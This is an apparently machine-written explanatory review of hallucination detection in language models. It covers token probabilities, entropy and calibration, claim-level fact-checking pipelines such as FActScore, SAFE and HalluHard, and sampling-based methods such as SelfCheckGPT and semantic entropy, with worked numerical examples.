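# Detecting hallucinations after or during generation, and steering language models by step-level confidence

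## Hallucination, confidence and the moment at which a detector acts

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it a small piece at a time. It sometimes produces statements that are false or unsupported but read as fluently as the rest. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and hallucination detection is the attempt to find them automatically. A detector can check an answer once it is complete, or score the text while the model is still producing it. Scoring unfinished text also makes steering possible, because the system can respond to a low score by stopping, trying another line of reasoning, looking something up or changing the next word.

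### Writing one token at a time

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is" it might give "Canberra" 0.70, "Sydney" 0.20 and "Melbourne" 0.10 (invented figures; a real model leaves a little for everything else). The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, in which the bar means "given":

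P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already chosen, and ordinary decoding never deletes a chosen token. If the model samples "Sydney", it continues a text in which Sydney is the capital, and likely continuations tend to agree with that claim.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, such as whether a number is prime or whether a chain of flights links two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but a model does only a fixed amount of computation per token. GPT-4 still began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and explained its answer afterwards. In one case it said that 9,677 is not prime, then gave its factors as 13 × 745, which actually multiply to 9,685. When the researchers asked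 about its false claims in a fresh session, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as wrong. It made those errors because the "No" was already in the text, not because it lacked the knowledge to avoid them.

Those models are old, but later work finds the same dependence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with how errors compound. If each step is right with probability p and nothing gets corrected, t steps are all right with probability pᵗ, so 99% accuracy per step leaves a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. The researchers then tested whether p stays constant. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in very large models.

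Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before answering, held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the old errors by ignoring them. The result does not show what happens when the error is inside the current chain of reasoning.

False context can still mislead newer models. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false passage to science and coding questions. The false passages cut accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average across 18 models, and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined claims in long, free-form answers. Claims that followed an unsupported claim were more likely to be unsupported than claims that followed a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71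 in one with 8 billion parameters. Both models are small by current standards, so the trend may not extend to the leading systems. If it does, catching a first error early could also prevent later errors.

### False facts, unsupported claims and wrong steps

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model output stating that the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, went extinct in 1885.

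A claim can also count as a hallucination because it conflicts with a source that the model was supposed to use. In another example from the taxonomy, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, also counts content that doesn't contradict the source but that a reader cannot verify against it. A claim can be true without being supported by the source, so a detector that compares a summary with its article will flag a true fact that the article lacks, but miss a mistake repeated from the article. A detector that checks claims against facts about the world will do the opposite.

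Papers use different terms for types of hallucination. Many call contradictions of the source "intrinsic" and unverifiable additions "extrinsic"; others distinguish failures of "factuality" from failures of "faithfulness". *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, keeps the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but measures extrinsic hallucination against the training data, so an answer that is outdated because the world changed does not count as a hallucination. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, the definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures, so two detectors with the same score on different benchmarks may be good at different things.

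A reasoning step can be valid in itself but rest on an earlier mistake. If a model writes "12 × 12 = 146" and then "146 + 4 = 150", the addition is correct but the product it uses is wrong. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each sentence two labels. The first records whether the step introduces something incorrect or unsupported, and the second records whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 39% of steps had the first problem and 59% of the partial chains had the second, so a detector that looks only for new mistakes would miss many sentences that build on earlier ones. Another language model, Claude 4.5, assigned the labels, and people checked a sample.

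Some work uses a much coarser definition. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, count any incorrect response as a hallucination, so an arithmetic slip and an invented citation belong to the same class. Below, "hallucination" means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact or, in reasoning, a step that is wrong or does not follow.

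### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of why models invent a birthday instead of admitting they don't know it. The account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and makes the generous assumption that this text contains no errors. One can then use the model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice this classifier's rate of misjudging statements, up to correction terms that are usually small.

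The classifier does well on spelling, which follows patterns, but not on birthdays, which follow none and where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In the idealised setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still not inevitable, because a system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

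Later training could teach that reply, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini therefore scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it makes almost three times as many errors.

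Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the penalty is t/(1−t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t, so a 3-point penalty sets the threshold at 75%. Their argument about scoring rests more on reasoning about incentives and a survey of ten popular benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for abstaining, than on experiments that train models under different scoring rules.

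A later test shows how the incentive to score well on accuracy works against a detector. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but it also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%, which would lower the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard.

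### Putting numbers on confidence

The simplest confidence score is the token's probability, which is 0.70 for "Canberra" in the example above. For several tokens the probabilities multiply, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. The product is always tiny for long texts, so researchers average over the length. A common choice is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 1.41 for these three tokens and would be 1 if the model were completely certain.

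Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The Canberra distribution has an entropy of 1.16 bits. A distribution of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has 0.16 bits, and four equally likely tokens have exactly 2. Entropy measures hesitation over words, which need not be hesitation over facts: a model may waver between "large" and "big". (Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, tries to get round this.)

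Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a response is true either. *PHRBench* averages entropy over all the tokens of a response. When the context was false rather than true, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.112, and its accuracy fell from 52% to 44%.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, it is calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if 60 are right. A plot that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that adjusts the model using rewards. The token probabilities of a finished chat model therefore can't be read directly as the chance that its answer is right.

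Other measures apply to the detector, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the share of wrong–right answer pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half. If a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Liu and colleagues report 0.63 when perplexity is the suspicion score, on a test of commonsense questions with a small Llama model.

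A working detector also needs a threshold. If it flags every answer that scores above 0.5, it catches one of the two wrong answers, a recall of 50%, and flags one of the three right ones, a false positive rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% without flagging any more right answers in this toy case, though it usually raises the false positive rate too.

If 70% of a model's answers are right, a detector that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is no better than chance because it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC can also fall while recall rises. Lu and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to judge each reasoning step. Between the first and last thirds of the reasoning, its AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82, while its recall at a fixed threshold rose from about a third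 to over 80%. They attribute the rise in recall to errors being more frequent and leaving stronger evidence late in the chain. The low early recall is a problem for steering because the detector missed most of the early errors, which are the ones most worth stopping.

False positives also accumulate when a detector judges every step. In the same study, the DeepSeek model's reasoning chains averaged 32 steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an error-free chain of that length would set off at least one alarm 81% of the time.

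### Signal, timing and action

Descriptions of detectors often conflate which signal the detector uses, when it uses it, and what the system does with the result. The term "uncertainty-based detection", for instance, specifies only the signal. The signal may be outside evidence, other answers from the same model, token probabilities or internal activations, and a system can use each one during or after generation. The table gives one example for each of the eight combinations of signal and timing, along with one possible action. Two rows describe simple designs rather than published experiments.

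| Signal | Timing | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | After | Chakrabarti checks the claims in an answer against the web | Count unsupported claims |
| Outside evidence | During | Simple design: search for each claim as its sentence ends | Rewrite the sentence before going on |
| Other samples | After | Kalai and colleagues compare two answers | Abstain if they are inconsistent |
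| Other samples | During | Simple design: sample several versions of the next step | Keep the version most samples share |
| Probabilities | After | Liu and colleagues compute perplexity over the whole answer | Flag the answer |
| Probabilities | During | Chakrabarti compares each next-token distribution with a stronger model's | Change the probabilities before the draw |
| Activations | After | Liu and colleagues measure how close each token choice was, then average | Flag the answer |
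| Activations | During | Lu and colleagues run a probe on each step | Flag the step |

A model produces probabilities and activations at every token as it writes, so reading them early takes little extra compute. Comparing an answer with other samples requires more generation, and checking it against outside evidence requires a claim complete enough to look up. The during-generation method in Chakrabarti's experiment needs more compute than reading probabilities or activations, because a stronger model has to run alongside the one that writes. It removed 35–74% of later unsupported claims, but anyone able to run the stronger model could also let it write the answer.

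The timing of a check can matter even when the signal stays the same. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a pipeline in which several AI agents pass text along four stages. The share of hallucinations that remained was 42.2 percentage points lower when identical checking tools ran at the handoffs between stages than when they ran only at the end. By the end, later agents had worked the errors into a narrative, which made them harder to check. The experiment concerns handoffs between agents, and the gain from checking between the sentences of one answer could be much smaller.

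The phrase "inference time" does not distinguish detection during generation from detection after it, because in machine learning inference is whatever a model does after training. The survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), *Hallucinations in LLMs*, divides a model's life into data, training and inference, and classes a study as detection if the study finds hallucinations after they occur. Liu and colleagues place their problem "during inference", although their detector takes the whole response as input. Zhang and colleagues use "inference strategies" to mean rewording the prompt and changing how the software picks tokens, neither of which involves a detector.

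Below, we use "detection during generation" only when the score is available before the text is finished, early enough to change what comes next. If a system computes a score at every token but checks it only after the last one, that is post-hoc detection. A probe that flags a bad step mid-answer counts as detection during generation, even if nobody acts on the flag.

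## Checking finished text against outside evidence

A checker can compare a finished answer with an encyclopedia, the web or a set of documents. A single verdict on the whole answer is rarely useful, because long answers mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. These checkers therefore split the text into claims and look up each one.

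### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes a biography of Elena Marsh, an invented Welsh chemist, that includes this sentence: "She was born in Cardiff in 1931 and won the Holt Medal in 1972 for her work on polymers." The checker first has a language model split the sentence into claims:

- She was born in Cardiff.
- She was born in 1931.
- She won the Holt Medal.
- She won it in 1972.
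- She won it for her work on polymers.

The second step makes each claim self-contained so that a search engine can look for evidence about it. For example, "She won it in 1972" becomes "The Welsh chemist Elena Marsh won the Holt Medal in 1972." The added description distinguishes her from other people called Elena Marsh, but it could be wrong. If she was Scottish, the checker might reject the claim even though the date is correct. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists two newer checkers that concentrate on this step, DnDScore and VeriFact, which refine claims using their context.

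The third step is retrieval. The software turns the claim into a search query and passes the best-matching passages to a judge, usually another language model. Suppose the search finds an obituary that lists Marsh's birth in Cardiff in 1931 and the medal in 1974, but not what the medal was for. The judge labels the first three claims "supported" and the last two "not supported". The obituary contradicts the claimed date of the medal but only leaves out the polymers, and many checkers use the same label for both.

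The last step combines the verdicts. Three of the five claims have support, so the sentence scores 60%.

That figure depends on the splitting rule. *VERISCORE* (2024) presents a checker that leaves out opinions and other uncheckable content. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, describes a claim in this scheme as one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The Marsh sentence would then contain two claims, her birth and her medal, and score 50%. Both rules are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable.

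### FActScore and its automatic judge

Min and colleagues introduced the standard version of this method. For a response y and a knowledge source C, they define

f(y) = (claims in y that C supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. It measures precision, the share of the model's claims that the source supports. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates these assumptions. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, weights claims by risk instead of equally.

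Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit the assumptions fairly well. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in a biography, which the researchers attribute partly to earlier errors leading to later ones.

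The human checks cost $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automatic version. A language model checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia, and one variant accepts a claim only if it also passes a second, probability-based test. The best variant estimated that 58.7% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported, almost exactly the human figure.

A close estimate of the average is weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. A judge that flipped a coin for every claim would estimate 50% and miss the human figure by only 8.3 points. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small Llama model combined with the second test, but estimated the average worse, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. Errors that cancel out are tolerable for ranking models, but not for finding the false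 claim in a single answer.

### Why precision alone rewards saying less

A model can raise its precision by leaving out claims. If S of its n claims are supported, removing a claim raises expected precision whenever that claim's chance of being supported is below S/n. For example, in an answer with 80% precision, deleting a claim that is 75% likely to be supported raises expected precision. Refusing to answer doesn't lower the score, because FActScore skips prompts that a model declines.

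Among the models Min and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40%, but Alpaca gave 17 facts per biography and Vicuna gave 46. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the abstention rate alongside the score.

Wei and colleagues took another route in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It searches the web instead of Wikipedia and adds a measure of recall, for which the user sets a target number of supported facts, K. *VERISCORE* adopts the same formulas:

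P = S/n

R = min(S/K, 1)

F₁@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

With K set at 30, a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets an F₁@K of 0.45, while a long answer with 24 out of 30 gets 0.80. The short answer has higher precision, 90% against 80%, but its recall is only 30%.

This score has its own bias, because it can reward guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds S/(n + K). For the long answer, that threshold is 40%. With K at 100, the value that *FactAlign* (2024) uses, it drops to 18%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so a model that optimised this score would add guesses that are more likely wrong than right, much as it would on the accuracy benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

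The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. *VERISCORE* sets it to the median number of claims that models produce in a domain, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a version of that rule, with GPT-5 as the checker. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that a median doesn't show how many facts a complete answer should contain, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. Separate reporting seems safer because readers can see whether a model improved by making fewer errors or by writing less.

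### HalluHard: does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Some older tests of long answers have become too easy. Even without web access, GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in all. The prompts tell the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

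Outside coding, the checker then tests whether each claim's cited reference exists and has the right details, and whether it supports what the model wrote. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper behind SimpleQA but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist.

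The table gives failure rates in percent. The two right-hand columns cover research questions only, and a claim can fail both tests.

| Model | Hallucination rate, four domains | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 7.0 | 29.5 |

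Web search nearly eliminated nonexistent references, but a large share of claims still lacked support in the cited source. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from search results, where the details of many papers are. Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which may explain why Claude's content failures fell further. In some cases the rate rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases.

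These figures don't mean that a third of what people read from such models is false, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and counted a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Half of the research questions concern papers with 5 to 30 citations. The four-domain average also combines the share of bad claims in three domains with the share of bad responses in coding, a stricter measure because a single error makes the whole response count as bad. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

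In the conversations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again in later answers. Hallucination rates rose over the turns in the domains that require citations. They fell in coding, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed the task. On a separate set of short questions, models often declined to answer about invented papers and artworks, but tended to make up answers about obscure real ones.

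### Where the checks go wrong

Splitting errors are fairly common, but many do little harm. *VetScore* reports a manual review of 120 text segments that found problems in 11. Five splits changed the meaning slightly, three were incomplete, two left a pronoun without a clear referent, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the splits changed the combined score by an average of 0.07 in the affected segments and by only 0.006 across all 120.

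Incomplete splits matter more when part of a claim is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the checker treats a statement with several parts as one claim and accepts it on evidence for only some of the parts. If the Marsh checker kept "won the Holt Medal in 1972" whole, the judge might accept it because the obituary mentions the medal, without checking the year.

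Retrieval can fail because the evidence is hard to find or because the checker reads too little of it. SAFE reads the short snippets that a search engine returns, not the full pages. Fan and colleagues explain that it may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. Their own judge opens web pages and PDFs. Two human annotators checked whether the source supported each of about 120 claims from ten responses. The full-text judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The difference is about seven claims, which is only weak evidence that reading full texts helps. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, which suggests that some of these cases are hard for people too.

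The choice of source also seems to affect "not supported" verdicts most. *FactAlign* replaced SAFE's web search with a Wikipedia search. Its count of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original SAFE's, but its count of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated retrieval errors from judging errors. They ran 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets through a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. In the first condition, the system searched a small collection of passages that annotators had marked as evidence. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so almost all remaining errors must have come from a later stage.

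The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of the 33, the judge abstained. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but automatic rules designed to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it. For example, one claim stated that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Ten judges from eight model families also abstained and had verdicts overturned when given the same passages, so these problems are not limited to one small model.

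In the second condition, the system searched full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the system lost accuracy on those whose correct label was "not enough information", presumably because a large collection nearly always contains something that looks relevant. Letting the system plan its searches or keep searching did not restore the lost accuracy. Extra searching therefore looks like a poor default remedy, at least until someone has checked whether the evidence was missing.

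A hallucination detector's most dangerous mistake is accepting an unsupported claim, because this falsely reassures the reader. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. The last column gives macro-F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims (higher is better). FIRE is a 2025 system that keeps searching until it can judge a claim.

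| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 62 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 61 |
| FIRE | 48% | 69 |
| FActScore | 47% | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 42% | 72 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 65 |
| EAVer | 36% | 74 |

Even the best systems accept more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, beats most of the pipelines that search. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because a pipeline's results also depend on the model it uses. It also scores only claims whose wording roughly matches the annotators' version, so systems that split text differently may be scored on different claims.

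EAVer is a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8. It groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each. If it is confident about a whole group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search and uses the evidence to check every claim in the group. EAVer runs about three searches per answer, compared with more than 100 for SAFE. The obvious risk is that it may be confident about a false claim and accept it without searching.

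### What to do with a verdict

A system can flag a doubtful claim, delete it or rewrite it. Lamba and colleagues call deleting and rewriting mitigation, which in their survey means improving or trimming an output that already contains a hallucination. Flagging is the most cautious choice because it leaves the text intact and lets the reader judge the evidence, but it also gives the reader more work.

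Deleting unsupported claims raises precision, but it can leave behind claims that depended on them. In the FActScore data, about 14% of InstructGPT's facts and 10% of ChatGPT's were irrelevant, mostly because they depended on unsupported earlier facts. If a biography includes an invented prize and then describes the ceremony, deleting only the prize leaves the ceremony unexplained.

Correcting a claim requires evidence for the right answer, which a "not supported" verdict doesn't always include. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For example, one biography called the baseball player Eric Hacker a league's pitcher of the year when he had been its pitcher of the week, which an editor could correct directly. In seven cases, the only evidence against the claim was that the relevant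 pages didn't mention it, so an editor would have nothing to put in its place. Another three were annotation errors, so a rewrite could have damaged a correct sentence.

The checker's accuracy also limits what rewriting can achieve. If the checker accepts 36% of unsupported claims, an editor working from its verdicts can fix at most the other 64%. Errors may also be harder to correct late. *The Hallucination Snowball* found that, in a multi-agent pipeline, checks at the end removed far fewer errors than the same checks between stages.

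None of this measures how much rewriting helps in practice. Min and colleagues explored correction only briefly and left it as future work. A fair test would have people, or at least a different checker, assess the revised text, because a system that edits until its own checker finds no errors will keep the errors that checker misses. The test would also need to count what the edit removed. In the Marsh biography, a system could change 1972 to 1974 and delete the mention of polymers. The sentence's precision would rise from 60% to 100%, but if she did win the medal for polymers, the edit would have removed a true fact.

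## Checking an answer against the model's other answers

For many claims, a fact-checker won't find a source, but it can still ask the model the same question several times. The answers should agree if the model learned the fact well and vary if it is guessing, because each guess is a random draw from a wide spread of candidates.

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) tested this premise on the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. They drew ten answers to each question and counted the distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the count averaged 3.89 when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in its prompt, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. The premise holds on average, but the counts for wrong and right answers overlap. Used as a suspicion score, the count has an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA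 and only 0.66 on CoQA.

The simplest detector based on this premise is self-consistency, which samples several answers and uses the share that match the main one as a confidence score. Kalai and colleagues ran the smallest version of this test, with two answers, on Gemini 3 Pro. Self-consistency began as a way to choose answers by majority vote, and some steering systems weight the votes by confidence.

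### SelfCheckGPT

Two paragraphs on the same subject almost never match word for word, so longer texts need a different comparison. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced one that needs only the model's text. The model first writes a main answer with randomness turned off. It then writes 20 more at a temperature of 1, where the software draws tokens with exactly the model's own probabilities. The method scores each sentence of the main answer by how poorly these samples support it.

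Manakul and colleagues compared five ways to compute this score. One measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. Another generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the sentence and the samples lead to the same answers. The method that needs the least computation checks for words in the sentence that rarely occur in the samples.

The other two worked best. The first uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, and averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. The second asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and takes the average. If 3 of 20 samples support "She won the Holt Medal in 1972", the sentence scores 17/20, or 0.85.

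The original test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The language-model version reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 93%, compared with 88% for the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities and 73% for random guessing.

Results were much lower on the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented. The same version reached 53%, against 30% for guessing. With the real Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples, it reached 65%, so the model's other answers are a usable but weaker substitute for a source. The method also required many calls to the judging model, about 160 for an average passage of 8 sentences checked against 20 samples.

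### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues turned the spread of meanings into a single number. They first sample several answers, typically ten, and group them by meaning. An NLI classifier is given each pair of answers along with the question, and two answers go into the same cluster only if each implies the other. The classifier needs the question because "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." In a manual check of 300 answers, the classifier was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA.

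The last step computes the entropy over the clusters:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability of cluster C. If token probabilities are available, P(C) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the cluster. Otherwise, P(C) is the share of samples in the cluster, a variant called discrete semantic entropy. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

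Clustering answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats, and it falls to 0.33 nats when the first two are grouped together.

Suppose a system asks a model ten times when Elena Marsh won the Holt Medal. Six answers say 1972, three say 1974 and one says 1968. The discrete version gives

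SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. The score is calculated for the question, so every answer to it gets the same score. If the obituary's date of 1974 is correct, the answer "1974" still gets 0.90, and the detector may flag it.

Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They tested six chat models on five sets of questions, including biology and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for entropy without clustering. A classifier trained on the models' activations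 also scored 0.69, and it did worse on types of questions absent from its training data.

The clustering rule can cause false alarms. A Llama model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the rule put the answers in separate clusters and the detector flagged a correct answer.

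### Errors that repeat

Now suppose all ten answers are "1972". They form one cluster with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers of "1974" would also score 0. No threshold can separate these two cases, and more samples won't help if they are also "1972".

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The method doesn't cover misconceptions learned from the training data or systematic mistakes in reasoning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for a question that the model gets wrong however it is worded.

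Estimates of how often errors repeat depend on which errors you count. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, all ten answers were identical. This is a lower bound on how often the model repeats an error, because differently worded answers can contain the same mistake.

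Models are much more likely to repeat an error when they are confident in it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68% of confident errors persisted across ten samples, and argues that training after pretraining makes this problem worse. Self-consistency did little better than guessing on answers whose token probabilities averaged at least 0.95, with an AUROC of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model.

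How well this check works also depends on the type of question. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompts for multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the models were wrong about as often, but their errors were mostly consistent. An agreement-based detector should therefore catch many more errors on the medical questions than on the misconceptions.

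Llama-3-8B and a version of it trained to follow instructions gave the same wrong answer to a medical question about a pregnant woman. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama-3-8B changed its answer, but the other version chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, every time. They conclude that current detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. Some correct answers are also lucky guesses that change with the prompt. If a detector flags one of these, a benchmark counts it as a false alarm, even though the user had good reason to doubt the answer.

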